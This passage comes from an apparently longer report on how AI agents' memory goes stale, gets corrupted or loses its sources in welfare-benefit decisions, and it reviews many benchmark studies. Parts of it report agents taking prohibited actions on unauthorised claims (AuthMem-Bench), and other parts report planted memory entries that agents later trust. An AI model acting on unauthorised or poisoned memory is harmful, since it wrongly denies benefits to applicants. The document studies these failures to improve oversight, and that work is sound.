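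The simulation is less informative about ordinary errors, because the note was a deliberately planted false rule about a group, whereas the argument mainly concerns false facts about individuals. Households with outdated incomes needn't live in one region or share another trait that an agency tracks, so a breakdown by group might not reveal them. Inspection is therefore more important for honest mistakes than for this attack, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers also tried a filter on new memory entries, which the section on memory controls examines.

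Hossain and colleagues extrapolate to about 8,900 wrongful denials a month in a system that handles 50,000 applications. They assume that 20% of applicants meet the target criteria and apply the small model's 88.9% rate under the simple rule (50,000 × 0.20 × 0.889 ≈ 8,900). Wrongful denials would then make up 17.8% of all decisions, far too many to leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged. The estimate combines the larger harm of the simple rule with the concealment of the five-factor rule.

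The five-factor results give a lower number. The note added five wrongful denials per 80 claims with GPT-4o-mini and six with Sonnet, which scales to about 3,100 to 3,750 per 50,000 claims. Even this range is based on eight applicants, and it assumes that every claim passes through the same memory and that nobody removes the note for a month.

### Human caseworkers' memories

Caseworkers also decide partly from memory, and nobody can audit what they remember. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Young (2022) reports that the researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*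 (2026) notes that legal rules requiring agencies to give their true reasons have limited effect, because it is hard to see into an official's reasoning.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it transparent enough. Hill argues that the hidden parts of human decision-making are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while AI systems vary more and change faster, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot. This is a reasonable worry about how models reason, but it has little bearing on an outdated income figure, which could mislead a caseworker in the same way.

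A better reply is that agencies already hold caseworkers to this standard. A SNAP reviewer relies on the case record, and a refusal based only on the caseworker's recollection is invalid unless the reviewer can confirm it elsewhere. The equivalent for an agent is a readable record of the facts it used and their sources. Zerilli and colleagues have a good objection to demanding a full account of how the model weighed those facts, but memory can be auditable without that account.

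Stewart gives three reasons to be stricter with algorithms: they repeat the same decision across thousands of cases, nobody can cross-examine them, and their precise scores allow exact tests of what would change the outcome. The first reason is the strongest for agents with memory. In the simulation, one note changed every later decision about eligible applicants in the targeted region, while a caseworker's mistaken memory usually affects only that caseworker's cases. Cross-examination probably matters less for benefits, since few refused applicants get to question an official under oath.

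### Errors in official records

Existing systems also make many mistakes. The US Department of Agriculture put SNAP's payment error rate at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, with $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments (USDA, 2026). An agent with imperfect memory could still improve on that rate. However, the rate measures wrong payments, whatever the cause, so it doesn't show how often the underlying records are wrong.

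The national rate of case and procedural errors in SNAP was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). This rate covers only refusals, suspensions and terminations, not all eligible people, and it includes late or unclear notices. A rate above 50% therefore does not mean, as FRAC takes it to, that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. The 17% of decisions that were inaccurate in 2023 is a better guide to wrongful refusals.

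The objection is right that agents should be compared with these systems and not with perfection, but that doesn't excuse unreadable memory. Reviewers could measure the errors in SNAP only by reading case records. Readable memory could also improve the official record. If the agency's database and the agent's memory were each right about income 98% of the time, with independent errors, both would be wrong in only 0.04% of cases, so comparing them would expose nearly every error. The agency can make this comparison only if it can read the memory, and the benefit would be smaller in practice because an agent often copies its facts from the database.

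### The cost of keeping no memory

An agency could avoid the problem by wiping the agent's memory after each session, but people would then have to explain and prove their circumstances every time. This burden also causes some eligible people to lose benefits. If eligible applicants had a 2% chance of dropping out at each of five repeated requests, 9.6% would drop out, the same share as in the example of five unreliable facts.

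The agency can also make mistakes in its requests. In fiscal year 2023, SNAP reviewers found problems with 17% of requests for verification and 16% of requests for contact. FRAC reports that states now demand more proof and require households to requalify sooner, while participation is falling sharply. Arizona's caseload fell by half between January 2025 and February 2026. FRAC attributes the decline to refusals and barriers facing eligible people, not a fall in need. But the new federal law also tightened eligibility, so paperwork can't explain the whole decline.

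Memory helps caseworkers too. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare, found that language models can help staff draw out a case's history. A worker who takes over a family's file would otherwise have to reconstruct that history or ask the family to repeat it.

These are good reasons to let agents remember, but not to leave their memory unauditable. In the benefit case, the agent could have shown the applicant the $3,400 figure and asked whether it was still right, which would have taken less effort than sending another payslip. Auditable memory costs more to build and requires keeping more personal data. An agency unwilling to accept that could let the agent remember contact preferences and require it to look up income in the database each time. Applicants would still have to repeat anything the database didn't contain.

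## Stale facts: why newer information does not always win

Stale facts differ from superseded and conflicting ones. One entry supersedes another when it replaces it as the current value, and two entries conflict when they can't both be true at the same time. The three conditions often occur together, but not always. From 1 April to 22 April the household's recorded income of $3,400 was stale but not superseded, because no newer figure had reached the agency. A wrong entry can also supersede a correct one, as the old payslip uploaded on 2 May did. An income of $3,400 in March doesn't conflict with an income of $1,900 in April unless the agent reads both as current.

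An agent can't correct a stale fact until it receives the newer value from outside. Even after receiving it, the agent may answer with the old one.

### How quickly stored facts go out of date

Suppose a fact changes at a constant average rate λ and the agency rechecks it every *T* months. The chance that the fact has changed *s* months after a check is 1 − e^(−λs). Averaging this over the whole interval from one check to the next gives the average share of such facts that are stale:

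share stale = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table uses a rate of 3% a month. This rate is illustrative, not a measurement of how often incomes change.

| Time between checks | Average share stale | Share stale just before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 months | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| 6 months | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| 12 months | 16.0% | 30.2% |

The earlier example of a decision based on five stored facts assumed that each was correct 98% of the time. If each fact has a 3% chance of changing in a month, the agency would have to check it about every six weeks to maintain that accuracy, even if staleness were the only source of error. With yearly checks, and five facts that change independently at this rate, more than half of decisions would rest on at least one stale fact. Real facts change at very different rates. A date of birth never changes, while the income of someone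 who works irregular shifts may change every month.

The formula assumes that every check returns current information, but the agency's database took three weeks to record the fall in income. If each check returns information that is *d* months old, the share becomes 1 − e^(−λd)(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT). A three-week delay raises the average from 1.5% to 3.5% with monthly checks, and from 16% to about 18% with yearly checks, so frequent checks lose much of their advantage when the source is slow.

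The formula also assumes that once the new value arrives, the agent uses it. Several experiments from 2026 tested this assumption.

### When memory holds both values

A similarity search ranks records by how closely their meaning matches the query, regardless of age, so it can rank a household's old income above the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this effect on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. A standard similarity search put an outdated statement first for 53% of questions about the current value, and a keyword search did so for 59%.

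Sorting the closest matches by date put the current statement first 92.5% of the time, but this didn't reliably improve the answers. The models received the top five statements, which still included the outdated ones. When the text showed no dates, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Murshed then compared two set-ups that returned the same current statement first for every question. They differed only in whether older versions of the fact could fill the other four places. Those older versions cut accuracy from 98.3% to 32.7% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 97.9% to 68.4% in GLM-4.6. Both models regained almost all of the lost accuracy when the text showed the year of each statement, so they could resolve the contradiction if they had reliable dates.

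Existing memory products don't always pass that information on. Graphiti, which shares Zep's design of marking old facts as invalid, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts in a smaller test. But its default search did not use the marks, and it ranked the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% when the search did use them. An agency using such a product could inspect the graph, see that the $3,400 link had ended, and wrongly conclude that the agent no longer used it.

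Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found that an old fact can cause errors even when the prompt explains which fact is newer. They numbered the statements in order and told the models that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 questions, they first gave a model the current fact and three unrelated statements, all short. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete value.

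Retrieving more text didn't help. In a separate test with 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though that text always included the current fact.

These drops probably overstate the risk for a fact such as income. The researchers used a benchmark whose updates are invented and often absurd. In one, the capital of France changes from Paris to Harare, so a model that answers "Paris" may be relying on its training and not on the older statement. No model has learned a particular household's income in training. Murshed's results are better evidence because the newer values were true and the two models could answer only 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions without any retrieved text. Together, the two studies suggest that old values compete with new ones, to a degree that varies greatly between models.

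In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside smaller open models. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answered with an old preference, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, so the model hadn't lost the information. Old values received a larger share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the earlier text influences the next word, in wrong answers than in right ones. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected many of the errors.

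Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If the current value has an attention score of *s*_c and *k* old values have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

P(current) = e^(*s*_c) / (e^(*s*_c) + e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₖ))

Each extra old value lowers this probability, even if the current value's score stays the same. If all scores are equal, one current value alongside five old ones has a one-in-six chance. The benefit case could come close to this, with five leftover copies of the $3,400 and one database row that holds $1,900. Real models don't score every mention equally, so one in six only illustrates why a single correction may not outweigh several old copies.

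Repeating an old value shortly before the question can also lead a model to give that value. In dialogues with such a repetition, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of answers. Some of those mentions could pass for a renewed preference, so a follow-up experiment labelled the mention as historical. Moving the labelled mention closer to the question still raised the error rate from 14.8% to 36.7%, although GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. An entry such as "Claim refused, over income" could have a similar effect on the household's next claim, and it has no label showing that the income it was based on is out of date.

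### When the old fact looks newer

Reliable dates resolved most of the contradictions in Murshed's test. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when dates are misleading. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, and 300 scenarios such as booking a meeting room. In half of these, the prompt included the correct value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar, and a stored note with an old value. The researchers then made the old note look more plausible in stages, for instance by giving it a later date.

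| Model | Followed a plain old note | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The largest model ignored every old note when the notes were plain, but followed every one at the final stage. A further experiment varied four features of the note separately. Giving the note a later date than the correct value raised the 8B model's reliance on it by 56 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for the 0.6B model. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points at every model size. The date effect appeared when the note was dated just one day later, then levelled off as the gap grew. The larger models also read dates more accurately, which may be why misleading dates affected them more.

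Following the later of two dates is often sensible, but it can mislead when the dates don't record when each fact was true. Murshed's dates gave the years in which each fact held, so they were a good guide. An agent that dates entries by when it wrote them would produce dates more like those in *The Memory Trust Gap*. Suppose the agent consolidates its notes on 1 May and writes "income above programme limit" under that date. The correct figure in the database is dated 22 April, so the outdated summary looks nine days newer. Each later consolidation could make the same old information look even newer.

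The other 150 scenarios supplied no current value, and the models followed the old note 92% to 100% of the time. This is unsurprising, since they had no other information. An agent that refuses the claim without querying the database is in the same position, and using a larger model would not prevent the error.

The evidence has limits. The largest model tested is tiny by 2026 standards. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, were also strongly affected by later dates, but this doesn't establish what a frontier model would do. The authoritative source was a line of text in a fixed prompt, so the experiment didn't test an agent that can query a database again when two values disagree. The problem also isn't specific to memory. The three smaller Qwen models followed the same wrong information more often when the prompt presented it as a document, so an agent with no memory could make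 this mistake with an old payslip.

### When nobody says that the fact has changed

People often mention new circumstances without saying that an earlier statement no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In a direct conflict, the old and new messages concern the same attribute. For example, someone who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as when someone who cycles to work mentions a broken leg.

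In the household's case, "my last monthly pay came to $1,900" would create a direct conflict with the stored income. "The warehouse has dropped its night shift" would create a propagated conflict, because the agent has to work out that fewer shifts mean less pay.

Chao and colleagues define both forms with two conditions. Let *v*ₒ(*a*) be the old value of attribute *a*, *m*ₙ the new message and *K* general world knowledge. First, the new message must imply, given *K*, that the old value no longer holds, written *m*ₙ ⊨_K ¬*v*ₒ(*a*). Second, no message since the old one may have stated this explicitly. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes a different attribute *b*, and the agent needs to know that *a* depends on *b*.

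The benchmark contains 400 scenarios, split evenly between the two forms, inside conversation histories of about 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions. For the cyclist, these would ask whether the person still cycles to work, request a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and request a commuting plan for the week. The table gives the share of acceptable answers for three models and for LightMem, the best of the five existing memory frameworks tested.

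| System | Form of conflict | Asks if the old fact still holds | Takes the old fact for granted | Needs the new fact for a task | Overall, both forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 92% | 30% | 71% | 55.2% |
| | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Direct | 76% | 4% | 39% | 31.3% |
| | Propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 35% | 2% | 29% | 15.7% |
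| | Propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% | |
| LightMem | Direct | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| | Propagated | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | |

The other four frameworks scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model that scored 8.7% without any framework, so the model accounts for part of their poor results. It can't account for all of them, because a prototype memory the researchers built on the same model reached 68.0%.

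Gemini recognised 92% of direct changes when the question asked about them, but caught the false assumption in only 30% of questions that took the old fact for granted. Failure to update old entries may be part of the reason. When LightMem received new evidence, the old evidence was among the three closest entries in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, and the system did not determine which was current until someone asked a question.

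The wording of that question then seems to strongly affect how often the model fails. The search ranked the old entry first for 88.2% of questions that asked whether the old fact still held and 84.5% of those that assumed it did. But when the results also included the new evidence, LightMem failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the questions with a false assumption. Search order alone can't explain this difference. It seems more likely that a direct question leads the model to compare the evidence, while a request for a maintenance plan leads it to write the plan. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores partly reflect how models follow instructions.

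Many office requests take a fact for granted. An official might type "Draft a refusal letter for this household, which is over the income limit" and receive a fluent letter, even if the agent would have reported the household's lower income when asked directly.

*STALE* may also make the problem look simpler than it is. All 400 scenarios contain a change, so a model that doubted every old fact would do well on the direct questions. In one example, a person used to life in Portland (apparently the one in Oregon) later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to infer that they have moved. A careful assistant might ask instead. An agency wouldn't want an agent to rewrite someone's address on such evidence, since a mistaken inference would replace a correct fact with a wrong one. Language models generated the scenarios, and members of the research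 team reviewed them. The scenarios concern everyday assistance, and although their attributes include income, employment and debt, none requires a model to decide a claim.

### Results on newer models

Recent models handle simple updates much better. Guo and colleagues gave models prompts in which one variable had 256 old values. GPT-4o answered with an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. In procurement and scheduling tasks with revised constraints, four reasoning models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The other responses were invalid outputs or technical failures, not choices based on outdated constraints.

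Models still make mistakes when they have to track a long series of changes. Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between storage slots, and asked models for the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures came from reaching its output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. The researchers caution that their tests don't estimate how often deployed agents fail.

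Decisions that combine several facts are harder too. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) collects scores on the benchmark that Poikarayil and colleagues used. On the longest histories, GPT-4o scored 60% on questions about a single fact and 5% on questions that required several linked facts. GPT-5-mini scored 78% and 28%. An eligibility decision is closer to the harder kind, because it may depend on income, household size and past benefits at once.

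Scores on *STALE* have also risen when models are given extra tools for managing memory. *TRACE* (2026) reports that a Gemini model scored about 90% on two groups of propagated conflicts with a layer that manages which memories are still valid. The section on memory controls covers this type of remedy. Even newer models do well on general memory questions when they have the full conversation history. *MemoryTax* (2026) reports scores of 92% for GPT-6 Luna and 95% for Claude Opus 5.5. That test doesn't isolate outdated facts, and none of the staleness experiments above included either model.

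The household's income changed only once, so the claim of 5 May is much simpler than a warehouse log. A recent model that received both figures with reliable dates would probably use the $1,900. But it may not receive both if the agent skips the database or relies on the summary, which contains no figure.

Even an agent that notices the discrepancy may not resolve it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on memories that conflict without showing which version is right. The models were better at recognising and diagnosing a conflict than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking for clarification. In the benefit case, the agent could record that two income figures exist and still refuse the claim without asking the applicant which one is current.

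## Wrong facts, lost sources and corrections that do not take hold

Wrong facts are harder to catch than stale ones, because no event such as a lost job prompts anyone to check them.

### How false facts enter memory

An agent can get a detail wrong when it writes to memory. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) describes a user who has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering an earlier dislike of them. The memory system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another example, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies by thanking "Linda and Joseph", but the system still stores the assistant's mistake, Mark, as a fact about the user.

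An agent can also store a guess as if someone had stated it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, found that Mem0's memory of a single session contained an average of 38.1 numbers that did not appear in the conversation. Some were correct calculations, but others were invented, including a count of pens that made a wrong total add up.

A neighbour, employer or former partner may also supply a false fact by mistake, and the agent may file it as the applicant's own statement. A true fact can end up in the wrong person's file, which the section on identity decisions covers. Someone can also plant a false fact deliberately. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a planted entry can persist across sessions and that agents later treat it as trusted knowledge.

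Chen and colleagues also measured how often memory systems invent or omit facts. They generated long conversations for 20 fictional users and listed about 15,000 facts from them that a system should store. They added distractors, false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. They checked the memory after each session so that they could distinguish facts the system never stored from facts it stored wrongly. The table gives results for histories of about 160,000 tokens per user.

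| System | Expected facts stored | Accuracy of everything stored | Distractors kept out | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 94.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 82.5% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 52.3% |

Zep has gaps because it offers no way to list what it stored from a given session, which would also be a problem for an auditor.

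Three of the four systems with full results stored fewer than half of the expected facts, and what they did store was often wrong. Mem0's entries that matched an expected fact scored 86%. The published counts imply that its other 5,700 or so entries scored about 14%, so most of its errors were in entries that the researchers hadn't expected it to store.

Storing more facts also meant storing more false ones. When the researchers padded each history to a million tokens with irrelevant text, Mem0 stored just 3.2% of the expected facts. MemOS stored 81.9%, but its accuracy fell to 43.8% and it kept out only 28.9% of the distractors. Few updates introduced a new error (about 1% at most), but this is not very reassuring, because missed updates can't introduce errors and so keep the rate low.

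Language models wrote these conversations and GPT-4o did the scoring, although human annotators rated 95.7% of a large sample as correct. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, which appears to be the company behind MemOS, so there is reason for some caution about MemOS's lead. Newer systems still have trouble. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) reports that its system missed 48.64% of updates on the shorter histories. This was the lowest rate in its comparison, which used different conditions from the table above. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that leads on recall in the million-token version but trails the best rivals on accuracy and on resisting false memories.

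### From "he may be working" to "he is employed"

Suppose a caseworker takes a phone call about another applicant and writes, "A neighbour says he may be working." The note records the claim that he is working, but it also shows that the claim came from a neighbour, that the neighbour wasn't sure, and that the applicant hasn't confirmed it.

At the end of the session, the agent shortens this to "Neighbour reports that he is working", which removes the doubt. A month later it merges the entry with others about work and income and writes "Reportedly working", which drops the neighbour as the source. The next summary has a line for employment status, and the agent fills it with "He is employed", though the neighbour may only have seen him helping a friend move house.

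No single step looks like fabrication, since each shortens the text and keeps what seems most useful. The last version is also the most convenient because, unlike the original note, it answers a yes-or-no question on an eligibility form. If the man later tells the agent that he has no job, memory will hold two unqualified, contradictory statements, with nothing to show that one is his own account and the other began as a rumour. An official who doubts the entry can't call the neighbour, because the entry no longer mentions one.

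### AuthMem-Bench

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this kind of loss authority collapse. Memory keeps a claim but loses the limits that its source placed on how anyone may use it. Let *p* be the claim, *H* the history it came from and ℓ\*(*p*, *H*) its correct authority label. If Π(ℓ\*) is the set of uses that the label permits, and Π̂(*m*) the set of uses that the stored memory *m* implies, then a false upgrade occurs when

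Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(ℓ\*(*p*, *H*)),

meaning that the memory implies at least one use that the source doesn't permit. A neighbour's report might permit a caseworker to ask the man about work, but not to record him as employed.

The benchmark AuthMem-Bench turns each of 50 existing customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and telecoms into seven pairs of histories, 350 pairs in all. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim directly. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that can't authorise the later action, such as a third party's report or a suggestion from the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The later task is the same for both, but the agent should act only after the first history.

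Module A tests how systems write memory. The researchers adapted the memory-writing instructions of Mem0, Graphiti, Letta and other systems, and ran seven sets of instructions on seven models. They found false upgrades in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other had none because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems omitted 74.0% of those claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and upgraded 17.8%, so claims that entered memory lost their limits about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate, 5.2%, but it stored only 11.2% of the unauthorised claims.

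The upgrade rate depended heavily on the instructions. It was 21.6% under a minimal prompt and rose to 55.8% when the researchers required the models to keep the claim. When they also required the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, it fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims as before.

Module B tests what happens afterwards. The researchers gave seven models a prepared memory and the later task, and varied what came with the claim.

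| What the agent received | Prohibited actions taken | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, with the most restrictive label that any source in the conversation called for | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim, with its correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
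| The claim, with its source described and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the agents were given only the claim, they acted on it about equally often whether or not its source permitted the action. The general warning and the blanket restriction made them act less often on all claims, including those they should have used. A description of the source helped surprisingly little, so keeping words such as "a neighbour says" may not be enough. A label stating what the claim could authorise helped much more.

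Module C runs the whole process, with a model assigning the labels automatically. The agent took 59 prohibited actions in 350 cases without labels and none with them, while the number of required actions it completed rose from 139 to 140. Only 70 of the cases were in the held-out test set, where prohibited actions fell from ten to zero. Zero in 70 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so this is good evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Labels can't restore claims that the system never stored, and the pipeline kept only 256 of the 350 authorised ones.

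AuthMem-Bench tests whether a source has permission to authorise an action, not whether its statements are true, even though an applicant may lie and a neighbour may be right. Its policy assigns authority by role. A user's statements can authorise actions, but tool output can't without the user's approval. That works when an airline customer is changing a booking. In a benefits office, however, the user may be a caseworker who types in the neighbour's rumour, while payroll data arrives through a tool. Labels based only on role could then give the rumour more authority than the payroll data. An agency would need its own rules about which source can establish which fact.

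### When a correction has nothing to act on

Kwon tested whether telling an agent about a mistake helps when its memory has kept a conclusion but lost the information behind it. In one problem, seven notebooks cost $4 each and nine pens cost $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted note gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model concludes that the total is $55. A new session then receives only a short memory of the first one and a correction, such as a message that the pens subtotal is wrong and needs rechecking.

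Kwon's measure is the reclaim rate,

Pr[*M*(*m*, δ) = *y*\* | the model had settled on a wrong answer],

where *M* is the model, *m* the memory, δ the correction and *y*\* the right answer. When memory kept only the wrong total, the reclaim rate on arithmetic problems was 0%. When memory of the same maximum length kept the list of items instead, the rate was 99% to 100%. Adding filler to the first memory didn't help, so the difference came from what memory kept and not from how much.

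That result follows almost from logic alone, because nobody can recalculate a total without the items. The models' behavior when they can't recalculate is more informative. They declined to answer when their memory was empty. When given the old total, Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly 17% of the time and Grok 4.3 did so 57% of the time. Four of the eight models compared did worse with the old total than with no memory. The other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both conditions. Kwon's main claim, that a lossy memory is worse than an empty one, therefore holds for half of the models when they can answer freely.

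The cautious models lost this advantage when they had to enter a number in a compulsory field.

| Model, with only the wrong conclusion in memory | Wrong answers in free text | Old wrong value entered in a compulsory field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

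With an empty memory, none of these models entered that value, although the compulsory field often led them to enter another wrong number. A compulsory income field on an eligibility form could create the same problem. If an official tells the agent to recheck a household's income, but its memory holds only "income above programme limit", the agent has no figures to recalculate. If the form does not accept "unknown", the agent may enter the old conclusion again.

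An official could supply the correct figure directly. In Kwon's test, Llama and Sonnet adopted it every time, but Opus did so only 22% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. Declining is reasonable when the model can't verify the new figure, but it leaves the official without a working correction.

Kwon also ran 12 customer-service cases in which the agent had to take an action on a simulated shop's records. When the agent could transfer the case to a person, GPT-5.4 and Opus always did. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange 79% of the time and Opus did so 4% of the time. The test is small, but it suggests that letting an agent transfer cases to a human caseworker can prevent harm even when its memory cannot be corrected.

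Existing memory software lost the necessary information in different ways. LangChain's running summary dropped the list of items. Mem0 buried the list under figures it had generated, while a simple search mostly returned messages that repeated the wrong total. Using a stronger model to write the memory raised the summary's reclaim rate from 38% to 88% but didn't solve Mem0's problem. Most of the errors in Kwon's study were planted, and the missing information was short. Keeping the source fails when it is too long to fit, and real case files are often long.

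*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) further supports keeping original text. The researchers built a simple system that searches the raw conversation, and it beat the memory systems they compared it with in six of seven settings. When they disabled Mem0's edits and deletions so that it could only add entries, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 67.4% to 69.4%, perhaps because only 1.9% of its decisions there had successfully changed or deleted an entry.

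Even when an agent's memory keeps every entry, a search may return a claim without its correction. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), for example, an agent retrieves a planned hike but not its cancellation.

### When other facts depend on the corrected one

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent updates dependent facts when the fact they depend on changes. In the cascade task, the user states a rule in advance, for example that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a particular medicine. When the diagnosis later changes, the agent should name the new medicine even though no one has announced the switch. In the absence task, one fact changes but no rule determines the new value of a fact that depends on it, so the agent should answer that the dependent fact is now uncertain.

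If *u*\* is the new value of the changed fact and φ is the stated rule, the dependent fact *v* becomes

*v*\* = φ(*u*\*) if there is a rule, and "uncertain" if there is not.

In the benefit case, an income of $1,900 is below the stated limit of $2,500, so "income above programme limit" should become "income below programme limit". Memory may also hold an old estimate of the rent the household can afford. No rule gives the new amount, so the agent should stop relying on the estimate and ask.

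The researchers ran six memory systems on 100 artificial histories of about 35,000 tokens. The systems averaged 3% on cascade and 1% on absence. A system earned credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change, so it couldn't pass by never having stored the fact.

These scores depend as much on the model as on the memory system. Every system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that scored 3% and 4% when given the entire conversation without a memory system. Bao and colleagues repeated the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 82% on cascade and 92% on absence when given only the relevant evidence, but 3% to 9% on cascade and 11% to 20% on absence when the evidence came through a memory system. The two studies count questions differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the model's reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap within the second study. A system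 that searched the raw conversation also scored only 4% on cascade.

Retrieving more text did not reliably fix the failures in *MEME*. With 20 or 40 passages retrieved, the model had received both the rule and the change in 45% of the cascade questions it failed and 84% of the absence questions it failed. The best-scoring setup, in which Claude Opus 4.7 maintained a plain text file, scored 32% on cascade and 59% on absence in a smaller test, at about 70 times the cost of the basic version. Opus recorded which facts depended on each other and, when one changed, rewrote those that depended on it. Using Opus barely helped Mem0 or Graphiti. Both break a conversation into separate facts, which removed the wording that made one fact conditional on another.

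Jung and colleagues state the dependency in the conversation, which makes their task easier in one respect than the propagated conflicts in *STALE*, where a model has to infer the connection. Real case files will contain both stated and unstated dependencies. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that even when every individual record is accurate, agents can act on an outdated verdict because changes elsewhere have invalidated the reasons for it. Recording those reasons made an agent nearly as safe as one that checked everything, with 37% fewer checks in the main test, but the benefit depended on how completely the reasons had been recorded.

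### An unalterable history and a duty to erase

The experiments on correction give more reason to keep old records. Keeping them already conflicts with a duty to erase personal data, and the conflict is greatest when the recorded fact is wrong.

Suppose the man in the neighbour's report asks the agency to erase "he is employed". If the agency deletes only that entry, the agent may write it again from the note of the phone call. If it deletes the note as well, nobody can show on appeal why the agency stopped his benefit, or find other decisions that relied on the same claim. And if the neighbour calls again, the agent will have no record that the agency already investigated and rejected the claim. A record of the rejection would help, but it would have to contain the claim the man wants erased.

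One compromise is to split the history between a permanent log and a separate store that the agency can erase. The log records that the agent used entry 17 on a certain date, and the store holds the entry's content. After an erasure, the history still shows that the agent used the entry, but not what the entry contained.

The log may also hold a hash, a short value computed from the content, so that auditors can detect tampering. An ordinary hash would reveal a fact as simple as a monthly income, because anyone with the log could quickly hash every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and look for a match. Mixing a secret random number into the calculation prevents this, as long as the agency destroys the number along with the content.

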